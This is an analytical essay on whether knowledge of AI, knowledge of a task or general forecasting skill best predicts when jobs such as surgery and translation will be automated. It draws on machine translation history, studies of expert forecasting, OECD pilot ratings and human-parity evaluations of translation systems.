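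For some years, sceptics of statistical machine translation had a good case. Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, reported that purely statistical methods had stalled at translating about 40% of sentences acceptably, and that IBM had begun to add linguistic knowledge. Even so, IBM's system did significantly worse in government tests than SYSTRAN, which used hand-written rules. Wilks could not imagine how a serious statistical method would translate "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall" into a language that must mark whether those who fell were men or women. He granted that generating whole novels would be trivial if a program could take account of 75,000 words at a time instead of three, but he thought more than three impractical. In 2024, Erdil wrote that many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about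 them.

Google replaced SYSTRAN's rules with statistical models in October 2007, Xconomy reports. "For us, it's a computer science problem, not a linguistics problem," Och said. Neural networks later replaced the statistical models, which translated phrase by phrase. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network trained to translate whole sentences, with no adjustments for particular languages. On simple, isolated sentences, the network made 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based system.

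General-purpose systems then overtook those designed specially for translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports on a yearly contest judged by professional annotators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, won in 9 of 11 language pairs, although the organisers described translation as "Not Solved Yet" in the paper's subtitle. The organisers deliberately chose harder texts the next year, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a related contest in which entrants in one track started from a general language model and tried to shrink it.

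Someone who had followed computing and ignored grammar would have foreseen the direction of machine translation better than most linguists, but the timing was harder to predict. The early optimists expected it to take five years and, by Och's account, it took sixty. A person who saw in 1988 that statistics would beat rules still had to wait nearly twenty years for Google to switch. The researchers whose approach lost out in Sutton's account were AI researchers who had relied on details of the subject, not practitioners, and Bar-Hillel and Wilks also worked on machine translation. The history supports paying attention to computation and general methods, which people with AI knowledge do not always do.

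### Judging AI by old tools

Practitioners mostly meet AI as a finished product, some time after researchers have moved on. A translator who judged the future in early 2016 by the mistakes of Google's phrase-based system was studying a method that Google was about to abandon. Even with a perfect list of those mistakes, she could have learned little about the system's successor. This is a reason to expect practitioners to misjudge the automation of their own work, though how far they do is an empirical question.

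Knowing AI offers little protection against the same mistake. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes Frey and Osborne's statement that computers depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning soon made that statement obsolete. He also reprints a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the leading AI researcher Andrew Ng, which does not include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise finds in its review of automation predictions that some methods rely on assessments of AI that later progress has made outdated.

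Erdil concedes that extending a trend is often more reliable for tasks that machines can already do at least minimally. It fails for tasks they can't yet do at all, because there is no trend to extend. For someone forecasting the automation of surgery, it therefore matters which parts of an operation a robot can already do, even if badly.

### A model of pace and delay

A simple model shows how much AI knowledge could be worth. Let the date when machines can do task i be

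T + d(i)

where T is a date set by the general pace of AI and d(i) is the task's own delay, which is negative for tasks that fall early. Suppose that T has a standard deviation of 10 years, that d(i) has one of 5 years, and that the two are independent. Variances then add, so the date has a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, and T accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of it.

When we compare two tasks, T cancels:

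(T + d(i)) − (T + d(j)) = d(i) − d(j)

If the two delays are also independent of each other, these are the standard deviations, in years, that remain for forecasters who know different things exactly:

| What the forecaster knows | Date of one task | Gap between two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| The general pace, T | 5 | 7.1 |
| The delays, d(i) and d(j) | 10 | 0 |

In this model, knowing AI helps a forecaster estimate how early or late the dates are overall, while knowing the tasks helps put them in order. An estimate of T would therefore help a government judge whether surgery will be automated in the 2040s or the 2060s, but not whether to retrain surgeons or shop assistants first.

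Even rough knowledge of T can improve a forecast more than excellent knowledge of the task. If the uncertainty is 10 years for T and 5 years for surgery's delay, the forecast's variance is 125. A researcher who cuts the uncertainty about T to 8 years lowers the variance to 89, while a surgeon who cuts the uncertainty about the delay to 1 year lowers it only to 101.

Forecasters can estimate the general pace without describing a single job. In a 2025 essay, Erdil reasons that machines already have about as much computing power as a human brain, so what they lack is an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers had used perhaps 10³⁰ so far. He treats every power of ten in between as equally likely to be enough. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will have covered 3 of the 15 powers, which gives them a 20% chance of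 finding the algorithm. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate depends heavily on the upper limit, and replacing 10⁴⁵ with 10³⁶ raises the 20% to 50%. Knowledge of AI may therefore be the right kind of knowledge for estimating T and still leave T very uncertain.

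The surveys also suggest that the model is too simple. If the researchers had changed their minds only about T between 2022 and 2023, every job's predicted date would have moved by the same amount. But the date for AI researchers moved much further than the date for surgeons, and the date for truck drivers hardly moved. Part of the reason may be that faster progress shortens every wait in proportion, so doubling the pace turns waits of 10 and 60 years into 5 and 30. The model would then apply to the logarithm of the wait, and a change in pace still couldn't change the order in which jobs are automated.

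Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the task also don't match up neatly with the two terms. Moravec's paradox is a claim about d(i), the difficulty of a task for a machine, and it comes from people who know AI. A surgeon knows what makes one operation harder than another for her, but someone has to work out what that implies for a machine before using it to estimate d(i).

### Robots, records and permission

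An AI researcher who trains language models may know very little about robots, and so may forecast the automation of translation well but that of surgery poorly. Defenders of such forecasts answer that methods spread from one area of AI to another. Computer vision was once a standard example of something hard for machines, until deep learning transformed it around 2012. In Walsh's survey, robotics experts and AI experts also gave similar answers.

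But *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* warns that a breakthrough in robotics could be as sudden as the one in vision. Being a robotics researcher did not help Moravec foresee the breakthrough in vision, even though most of the ideas behind deep learning existed before he published his book.

Bar-Hillel warned of the "80% fallacy", the belief that the final 20% of a job will take a quarter of the effort that the first 80% took. He thought it would take many times as much. The remaining work may also depend on things that only people in the trade have. The website Machine Translate lists a paper on specialist terminology from the 2026 translation conference with the subtitle "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". Supporters of the AI-first view can answer that IBM's linguistic additions looked indispensable in 1993, but by 2016 Google's system needed no adjustments for particular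 languages.

That answer leaves out where the data came from. IBM's group didn't need translators to explain their work, but it did need their translations, which the Canadian parliament had paid for and kept in computer-readable form. Later systems, such as Google's (Och, 2006, *Statistical machine translation live*), also learned from human translations. Surgeons don't routinely leave such a record. Their operation notes describe what they did, but not how hard they pulled. People who work in hospitals are the ones to ask whether that information could be collected and how long it would take.

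Physical and regulated work may also face long delays. Epoch AI's review criticises most predictions for covering what machines could do in principle and leaving out costs, the reorganisation of work and society's decisions. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and people are only now arguing about whether to ban them. Those who think knowing AI matters more reply that the survey questions are about feasibility, so slow adoption does not count against the forecasts.

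For surgery the two are hard to separate, because a robot that must learn partly by operating on patients needs permission to do so before it is competent. If such obstacles raise the standard deviation of d(i) from 5 years to 15, T accounts for only 31% of the variance (100/325), and knowing the task becomes more useful than knowing AI, even for predicting the date.

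## The case that forecasting skill matters more than either

Some people think that knowledge of a subject improves forecasts only up to a fairly modest level, and that beyond it accuracy depends on how well a person weighs evidence and assigns probabilities. If they are right, a journalist with a record of accurate forecasts who has read a few good articles about surgical robots might predict when surgery will be automated more accurately than a roboticist or a surgeon. People who put AI knowledge first and people who put task knowledge first both assume instead that a good forecast about surgery comes from knowing a lot about something.

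In *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, Armstrong (1980) reviewed studies of prediction in fields such as finance, psychology, medicine and sport. He concluded that expertise above a very low level has almost nothing to do with accuracy in forecasting change, and he advised hiring the cheapest expert. The title refers to his claim that "suckers" will pay for seers even though seers do not exist.

A study by Austin Grigg, which Armstrong calls typical, compared psychologists who had doctorates with trainees and undergraduates. Everyone listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would fill in three personality tests. The trainees did as well as the psychologists, and both groups did significantly better than the undergraduates.

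Armstrong found three studies in which experts did better, all by small margins. The one closest to automation is George Wise's check of 1,556 predictions published in the United States between 1890 and 1940 about social, technological, economic and political change. People with experience in the relevant field did slightly better than outsiders. Armstrong commented that an advantage visible only in large samples is of no practical use to someone listening to a single expert.

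He made an exception for judging the current situation, where experts did seem useful. So an AI researcher's account of what surgical robots can do now could be worth having even if the researcher's predicted date for automation is not.

### Twenty years of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting. Between 1984 and 2003, 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts made 28,000 predictions for him about politics and economics, according to his own summary, *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* (University of Pennsylvania). *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, describes the method. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three, and Tetlock scored the answers for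 calibration and discrimination.

The experts in Tetlock's study typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance, and less accurate than a simple rule predicting that the recent past would continue. Neither years of experience nor working in their own specialty made them more accurate. *The Limits of Expertise*, from The Scholar's Stage, quotes Tetlock as saying that we reach "the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly". He saw no reason to think that contributors to top journals judge new situations better than attentive newspaper readers do.

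Summaries of the book often leave out the Berkeley undergraduates, who answered the same kind of question and did far worse than the experts. Some knowledge mattered a good deal, as it did in Grigg's study. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, notes in its summary that the experts who answered outside their specialty were still sophisticated professionals. A specialist on France who answers a question about Brazil knows a lot about how governments fall, but a machine learning researcher who answers a question about surgery may know no medicine, and may therefore be closer to the undergraduates than to the experts.

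The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock's test was unfair to experts. The three outcomes it offered were all plausible, so experts got no credit for knowing that the economy will not grow by a million per cent next year. He argues that easier questions would have revealed their knowledge. A survey that asks respondents to fill in a year allows absurd answers, so expertise may count for more in automation forecasts than it did in Tetlock's study.

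The experts' accuracy did vary with their style of thinking. Using terms from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they knew one big thing and applied it everywhere, and "foxes" if they knew many small things, distrusted grand theories and could see the case for opposite outcomes. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-term forecasts within their own field. An AI researcher who has one firm theory of how AI will develop and predicts when machines will do every job is making that kind of forecast.

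Sometimes, though, the hedgehog is right, as the people who bet on data and computation in machine translation were. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs defended themselves by saying that their long-term trends would eventually prevail. But their theories contradicted one another, so few of them could be right.

### Predicting an experiment

Political forecasts can fail for many reasons, including bad luck. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran a cleaner test of forecasting. They paid 9,861 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point each time. The task had 18 versions, which differed in essentially one paragraph about the reward. One version paid 10 cents per 100 points, while others relied on charitable giving or comparison with other workers. Forecasters saw the average scores for three versions and predicted the averages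 for the other 15.

The 208 academic experts who completed the forecasts were economists and psychologists who study behaviour. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. Experts who had written a paper about the motivator in question were no more accurate than the others, and neither were those who had run studies on the same website. Doctoral students did at least as well as the professors.

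Averaging forecasts helped far more than choosing an eminent expert. A single expert's forecast missed the true score by 169 points on average. The average forecast of five experts missed by 114, of twenty by 99, and of all 208 by 93. The error shrank little after twenty experts, as would be expected if most of the remaining error came from a bias they shared.

DellaVigna and Pope also asked 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 workers from the website, most of whom had just spent ten minutes pressing the keys. All three groups predicted the scores less accurately than the experts, and the workers did worst, mainly because their guesses were generally too low. But individuals in all the groups were about equally good at putting the 15 versions in order. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, the workers' order had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order,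 compared with 0.83 for the experts.

Expertise improved the overall level of the forecasts but not the ranking. The AI surveys may also be less reliable on level than on ranking, since a change of wording shifts their dates by decades but leaves the order of the jobs fairly stable. Knowledge of the work may not explain the workers' success, because undergraduates who lacked it ranked the versions about as well as the experts.

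Accuracy on one question predicted accuracy on others, especially among non-experts. A non-expert who came 100 points closer on one version of the task came about 30 points closer on the others, which is why organisers sometimes test forecasters on questions with known answers. DellaVigna and Pope used this kind of accuracy, along with effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students. Those students' errors on other questions were about 15% smaller than the experts'.

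A key-pressing task is much simpler than surgery. Forecasters could learn nearly everything relevant from one page of instructions, so the non-experts had little disadvantage. The experiment is good evidence that eminence adds little once people have the basic facts, but it cannot show how much someone needs to know about an operation before forecasting its automation.

### Experience without feedback

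Twelve years of experience make a surgeon better at surgery, so it is odd that they did not make Tetlock's experts better at forecasting. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer an explanation. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on the errors of intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions that an expert's intuition must meet to be trustworthy:

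1. **A regular environment.** The situation must contain cues that reliably go with what happens next.
2. **Practice with feedback.** The expert must have had enough chances to learn those cues, with quick and clear news of the result.

Nurses in a unit for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, though at first they could not say how they knew. Infections give early signs, and the nurses had seen many sick babies and soon found out which babies were ill. People who pick individual shares fail the first condition, because share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them.

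The conditions apply to particular judgments, not to people. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid bills and poor at spotting fraud. Here is how the two conditions apply to judgments about surgery and AI:

| Judgment | Regular environment? | Practice with feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon judges whether a vessel will tear | Mostly | Yes, often within minutes |
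| An AI researcher judges whether a change will improve a model | Partly | Yes, once the test results are in |
| Either of them names the year when machines will do surgery | Unclear | None |

Surgery will become fully automatable only once, and a researcher who predicts 2053 may have retired by then. Neither profession gives its members many such forecasts to learn from. Skill in the first two rows can even harm judgment in the third. Kahneman thinks that good feedback on short-term judgments makes professionals too confident about long-term ones.

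The conditions concern intuition, but forecasters can instead extend a measured trend or work through a calculation, as Erdil did with computing power. Few survey respondents, however, had thought hard about even the arrival of human-level AI, so many of their dates for the automation of surgeons' work were probably close to hunches.

This argument also applies to practised forecasters, because their feedback comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years, not from questions about 2053. Kahneman and Klein read Tetlock's results as a sign that large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast over the long term. If the same is true of automation, forecasting skill will help no more with distant dates than knowledge of surgery or computer science. There is some evidence against this view. According to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book, the people who did best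 on short-term questions also did best on longer-term ones and on questions outside their field.

### Specialists and their own technology

Caring about their subject could also bias specialists. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, looked for this bias in two large surveys about future technology, in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Both used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously in rounds and see the group's answers in between. Respondents also rated their own knowledge of each topic.

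The more people said they knew, the more optimistic they were. Top specialists in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributes the specialists' optimism to their involvement in the technology and their tendency to underestimate the problems of making it work and getting people to use it. He recommends panels that mix specialists with people who know less about the topic.

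If this holds for robotics, people who build surgical robots will tend to predict automated surgery too early, and those who work for robot manufacturers will err the most. Choosing respondents for their knowledge of robots would then favour people who know more about grippers and cameras but are more biased towards early dates.

Only part of the bias that Tichy describes would affect the survey questions on surgeons, because those questions are about feasibility. Specialists' optimism may also be justified, since they may know of progress that others have missed. Walsh's survey shows no sign of this bias, since his robotics experts put slightly fewer jobs at risk than his AI experts did.

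### What skilled forecasters do

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the European Union by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. Simple training in probability improved people's Brier scores, and an elite group, called superforecasters, stayed ahead across years and types of question. According to Tetlock's summary, the project's forecasts were reportedly 30% better than those of intelligence officers who could read classified information. If so, the project's forecasters had enough skill to make up for knowing much less than the officers.

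Good forecasters gather evidence from varied sources, work in teams, keep score and admit mistakes. Three of their habits bear directly on automation.

A forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Tetlock's experts would have done better by always predicting the most common outcome, where they knew it. For surgery, a forecaster might list 50 jobs that people once expected machines to take over within 20 years. If machines took over 10 of them, the starting estimate is 20%, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about surgery. Deciding which jobs are similar is difficult. Watchmaking and butchery both involve skilled hands, but choosing the better comparison takes some knowledge of surgery.

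**Splitting the question.** Suppose that automating surgery by 2045 requires three things. A forecaster gives a 60% chance that robots will handle soft tissue well enough. If they do, there is a 50% chance that they will also cope with surprises, and if they manage both, a 70% chance that they will be cheaper than surgeons. The overall chance is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

A roboticist can now challenge the first number and a surgeon the second, which is much harder when the forecast is a single date.

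Splitting a question can also make forecasts worse. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then had them put probabilities on many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but on average they came to 1.58, and for foxes to 2.09. Collins reports that even after the foxes scaled their probabilities to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs. Listing the requirements for an outcome can make the estimate too low. Seven steps at 80% each give a 21% chance, so a forecaster who keeps thinking of further obstacles can make almost anything look unlikely.

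**Revising often, and by enough.** Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that surgical robotics is on a fast path. On a fast path, there is a 60% chance that a robot will remove a gallbladder unaided by 2030, and on a slow path a 10% chance. If it happens, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the fast path:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

The forecaster should therefore move up by 42 percentage points. When events surprised Tetlock's experts, foxes moved about 59% as far as the rule required and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up at 55% and a typical hedgehog at 38%. People surveyed only once have no chance to revise their forecasts.

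### From politics to technology

The obvious objection is that AI is not like politics or key-pressing. Armstrong said that his theory might not apply everywhere. Technologies often follow measurable trends, while elections and coups mostly do not, and people who know a field should have an advantage where it follows such trends. The modest knowledge that forecasters need may also go out of date faster in AI than in politics. Base rates have a similar weakness, because the jobs that machines failed to take over in slower decades may be a poor guide to the next decade.

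Supporters of forecasting skill can reply that some of the evidence concerns technology. Wise's 1,556 predictions included technological ones, and the experts' advantage was slight. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, cites an earlier analysis that found little difference in accuracy between experts' and non-experts' predictions about AI. It also describes a 1973 poll of 63 people working in or around AI. Seventeen expected adult-level AI within 20 years and 26 thought it would take more than 50, so people who knew the field still disagreed widely. Outsiders can also extend the trends that researchers publish as easily as insiders can.

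This reply works better for distant dates than for near ones. Nobody in 1973 had much evidence about when human-level AI would arrive, so experts had little relevant knowledge to draw on. But a roboticist predicting whether a robot will stitch a wound unaided within two years may have seen unpublished trials, and an outsider can't learn the results of those trials by practicing with probabilities. Forecasts about AI whose dates have passed are a fairer test of the two groups than forecasts about elections or key-pressing.

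## Whether outsiders can judge what a task requires

In 2022 the OECD ran two pilot studies in which computer scientists had to judge work from descriptions of it. The studies were part of a project to track how AI compares with human skills, so that governments can plan education. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, the studies needed new methods, partly because computer scientists are often unfamiliar with occupational tasks.

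### Thirteen tasks from vocational tests

Kalamova describes both studies in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. The project took 13 tasks from nine German and American tests that certify workers in six occupations. In one task, a nurse moves a paralysed patient, and in another, a product designer creates a new container lid. Others came from office work, metalwork, cosmetology and dental assistance.

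In July 2022, 12 computer scientists had a week to rate the tasks online, and a week later they met for three hours to discuss the results. For each task they gave their confidence that AI could carry it out, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, or answered "Don't know". They were to consider existing techniques, allowing for reasonable preparation, and to think only of the end result, so a machine that worked quite differently from a cosmetologist would still count. The experts were comparing tasks with present technology rather than making predictions, and Armstrong thought experts useful for this kind of judgement.

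Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%. The dental assistants' tasks scored high, since AI was already good at looking things up, while tasks that needed manual precision scored low. Kalamova counts a task as settled if at least seven of the 12 experts leaned the same way. By that rule, the group settled 9 of the 13 tasks, judging that AI could do four but could not yet do the other five. It split on one task each from product design, metalwork, cosmetology and office work. Seven out of 12 is a low threshold for consensus, because it can leave five experts who disagree or don't know.

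The experts could all have agreed and still been wrong, because the studies only collected opinions. No machines attempted the tasks, and no nurses or metalworkers rated the tasks for comparison. But the details show where the experts were guessing.

The experts' average confidence was higher for most of the tasks with short descriptions than for those with long ones. The two cosmetology tasks are the best example. Average confidence was 19% for chemical waving, which the materials described thoroughly, and 35% for a manicure, which had only a short description. Kalamova offers two explanations. A short description may leave out key points and so make the work look simpler than it is. Or the task may really be simpler, since a manicure probably takes less dexterity and carries less risk than working on someone's head.

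The study cannot separate these explanations, because no task appeared in both a long and a short version. If shorter descriptions do raise ratings, averaging the ratings would not remove the error, since all 12 experts read the same text. Frey and Osborne's labellers also worked from written descriptions and could have made the same mistake. The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers to predict when surgery would be automated, but gave them little more than the name of the job.

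Some task descriptions left out important details, so the experts had to fill the gaps with their own assumptions. For example, the description of one task, making a 3D computer model, did not specify the object. Some experts searched the internet for explanations of engineering, nursing and cosmetic procedures. They also made different assumptions about the machine that would do the work. Some tasks look feasible for a specialised robot in a factory but not for a general-purpose one in a salon, and a specialised robot might cost far more than the worker.

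Several experts, including some in robotics, admitted that they did not know enough about metalwork or cosmetology to say whether existing robots could meet the demands. Those roboticists knew what a robot arm can do, but not how firmly a cosmetologist winds hair around a rod. The four roboticists were still somewhat more confident on average than the other eight, especially about the physical side of metalwork and product design. That would fit Tichy's finding that specialists are optimistic about their own technology, but with four people it could easily be chance.

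The experts did notice some of what they were missing. One complaint was that the waving task did not mention hair type, which affects how long the product must stay in. They also found it easier to judge a task once the survey had split it into steps. They thought AI could choose the right materials and keep the workplace clean, but considered placing rods in a client's hair one of the hardest steps. Outsiders who are given a list of steps can therefore say something useful about which ones would be hard to automate, even if they could not write the list themselves.

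A list of steps can also mislead because, as the experts pointed out, errors accumulate. If a robot gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and any failure ruins the result, it completes the task only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To use that calculation, a forecaster has to know which failures ruin the result and which ones a worker would fix.

### Rating abilities instead of tasks

The follow-up study in September 2022 tried to get around the experts' ignorance of the work. A computer scientist who knows nothing about putting waves in hair might still know how dexterous robots are. If someone can say how much dexterity the task takes, comparing the two levels should show whether a robot could do it.

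The project kept nine of the tasks and dropped the written ones and those described in little detail. It borrowed 18 categories of ability from the McKinsey Global Institute, such as fine motor skills, navigation and logical reasoning, and chose the few that seemed most relevant to each task. For each ability, the experts used a three-level scale to rate what AI had reached and what a human needs for the task. A task's score was the share of its abilities in which AI matched or exceeded the human requirement.

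The results were disappointing and agreed only partly with the July ratings. Experts found the categories vague. The example for basic language generation was web search results, which belong under information retrieval. The experts could not tell what "human-level" meant on the scale, or whether to rate AI's dexterity in general or only at the particular task, and many answered "Don't know".

Kalamova acknowledges a flaw in the scoring, which weighted all abilities equally. Suppose waving hair takes five abilities and AI has four of them. The score is 80%, but if the missing ability is handling hair, AI cannot do the task at all.

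Another problem was that the study asked the same computer scientists what the tasks required of people, so it still relied on task knowledge that they lacked. Splitting work into abilities lets AI experts apply what they know about AI, but they still need to know what the task requires. The project also provided videos of people doing the tasks. Experts found these useful for unfamiliar work, though some felt that the videos mainly reinforced what they already knew.

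The experts' judgements about AI went out of date quickly, too. In July they had rated writing concisely for a particular reader and documenting work steps as moderately hard for AI. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and in follow-up meetings the experts said it had closed part of the gap between AI's abilities and what these tasks require. The skills needed to wave hair had not changed in the meantime. An expert's account of AI may therefore need replacing within months, even though a practitioner's account of a task may stay useful for years.

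### The human-parity dispute

The OECD pilots had no practitioners' ratings to compare with the outsiders'. Many such ratings exist for machine translation, where professional translators and outsiders have judged output from the same systems.

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. The team did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text.

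This definition is flawed because a machine can reach parity either by translating well or because the judges miss its mistakes. Two groups of researchers re-evaluated the translations Microsoft had released, using different judges and a different procedure.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had five people rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's, with the neighbouring sentences in view. Two were professional translators. The other three were bilingual researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that includes machine translation, so they had AI knowledge without a translator's training. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professional translators but showed them both single sentences and whole articles. The verdict on the same system depended on the arrangement:

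| Study | Judges | What they judged | Human or machine better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues | Bilingual crowd workers | Single sentences | No significant difference |
| Toral and colleagues | AI researchers | Sentences in context | No significant difference |
| Toral and colleagues | Professional translators | Sentences in context | Human |
| Läubli and colleagues | Professional translators | Single sentences, for meaning | No significant difference |
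| Läubli and colleagues | Professional translators | Whole articles, for meaning | Human |

The AI researchers in Toral's study placed the human translation slightly ahead of Microsoft's, but the gap was much smaller than in the professional translators' judgments and could have been due to chance. The translators also agreed with each other more often, though agreement was low in both groups. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the translators scored 0.25 and the researchers 0.13. With only five judges, the comparison is fragile. It also doesn't separate expertise from language background, since all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the translators was a native English speaker.

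Läubli's results show that even experts need to see enough of the work to judge it well. Excluding ties, translators who compared single sentences for meaning preferred the human version 86 times out of 189. When they compared whole articles, they preferred it 104 times out of 178. One article was about an app that lets drivers ask for a parked car to be moved. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but Microsoft's system gave it three different names. Each name might pass in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article would be confused. The system translated one sentence at a time, so testing it on isolated sentences hid one of its main weaknesses.

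Another hidden problem was that half of the Chinese test sentences were human translations from English, made for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text and so easier to translate again. Toral and colleagues found no significant difference between Microsoft's version and the human one on those sentences, but the human version was clearly better on sentences originally written in Chinese. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) attributes the parity findings to such weaknesses in the design of the evaluations.

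*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) later made a much larger comparison. It re-judged translations from the 2020 round of the yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked every error in ten versions of the same texts, without knowing which versions came from machines. Major errors carried a penalty of 5 points, and most minor errors a penalty of 1. In both language pairs, the professionals rated every human version above every machine version.

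The contest's own judges had ranked the translations very differently. For English to German, a mix of researchers and translators had placed the three human versions first, fourth and tenth out of ten. Linguists had produced the tenth-placed version by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as they could. For Chinese to English, crowd workers had ranked the one human translation they saw below all eight machine translations. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check word by word. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* confirmed this tendency in 2025. The crowd workers were judging how literal a translation was, which is not what translators mean by a good translation.

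This is good evidence for the critics' claim that outsiders err in one direction. In 2018 and 2020, people without a translator's training were too generous to machines, and adding more raters would not have fixed this. The professionals also disagreed with each other, mainly about how severe the errors were. On the Chinese texts, the strictest of the six gave nearly 80% more error points than the most lenient. Yet a separate group of professionals, using a simple 0–6 scale, put the systems in much the same order. Like the forecasters who ranked DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiments, the professionals agreed more about the order than about the absolute level.

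### Professional ratings since 2022

Those verdicts describe machines from before 2021, and professionals' opinions have since changed. WMT still uses the method of marking every error, and it includes the human reference translation among the entries. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the results. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year it ranked 8th of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two human translations from English to German ranked 6th and 9th of 19.

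Kocmi and colleagues report that in the 2025 contest, which used harder texts, professional annotators placed the human translation in the top group (the entries with no clear winner among them) for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Comparable professional ratings of 2026 systems do not appear to be out yet, but those systems are more capable than those of 2025, so human translations would probably not reach the top group more often now.

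In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) recruited 13 professional linguists to judge English-to-Russian translations by the 2024 systems and gave them as long as they needed. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which had a system in the comparison, though not one of the top performers. The linguists typically spent over six minutes on each passage, against 34 seconds for the contest's annotators, and found about seven times as many errors (4.66 per passage against 0.65).

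The linguists judged more carefully than the contest's annotators, and this moved the human translation down on one measure and up on another. It fell from first to third on a score based on counting errors, but rose from third to first, narrowly, on overall ratings out of 100. The linguists rated two machines, Dubformer and Claude 3.5, above the human for accuracy, but rated the human highest for fluency, at 87 against 84 for the best machine. Whether machines had overtaken the translator therefore depended on whether the reader cared more about exact meaning or natural Russian. A lawyer and a novelist would answer differently, and part of a translator's job is knowing which matters for a given text.

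The study also weakens the simple contrast between professionals and amateurs. A third group spoke excellent English but were not required to have a translation degree. Using the same method as the contest, they spent two and a half minutes per passage and found five times as many errors as the contest's annotators. Popov and colleagues suggest that the choice of judges may matter more than the scoring method. But the groups differed in time spent as well as in who was judging, so part of the difference may come from patience rather than expertise.

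Evaluators with enough patience are also hard to find. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* describes a 2025 test on texts from 33 companies, in which the companies' official human translations ranked last of five versions. Only two of the 24 people recruited to mark errors finished the work, so the result is based on two people's opinions.

People can translate better than a contest's reference translations do. Kim and colleagues found at least one error in between 19% and 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair. The contest texts are also only part of what translators handle. The 2025 organisers picked subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, which leaves out contracts and medical records. The English "literary" text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. A machine may not be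 able to do everything in a translator's job, even though professionals now often prefer its version of such texts.

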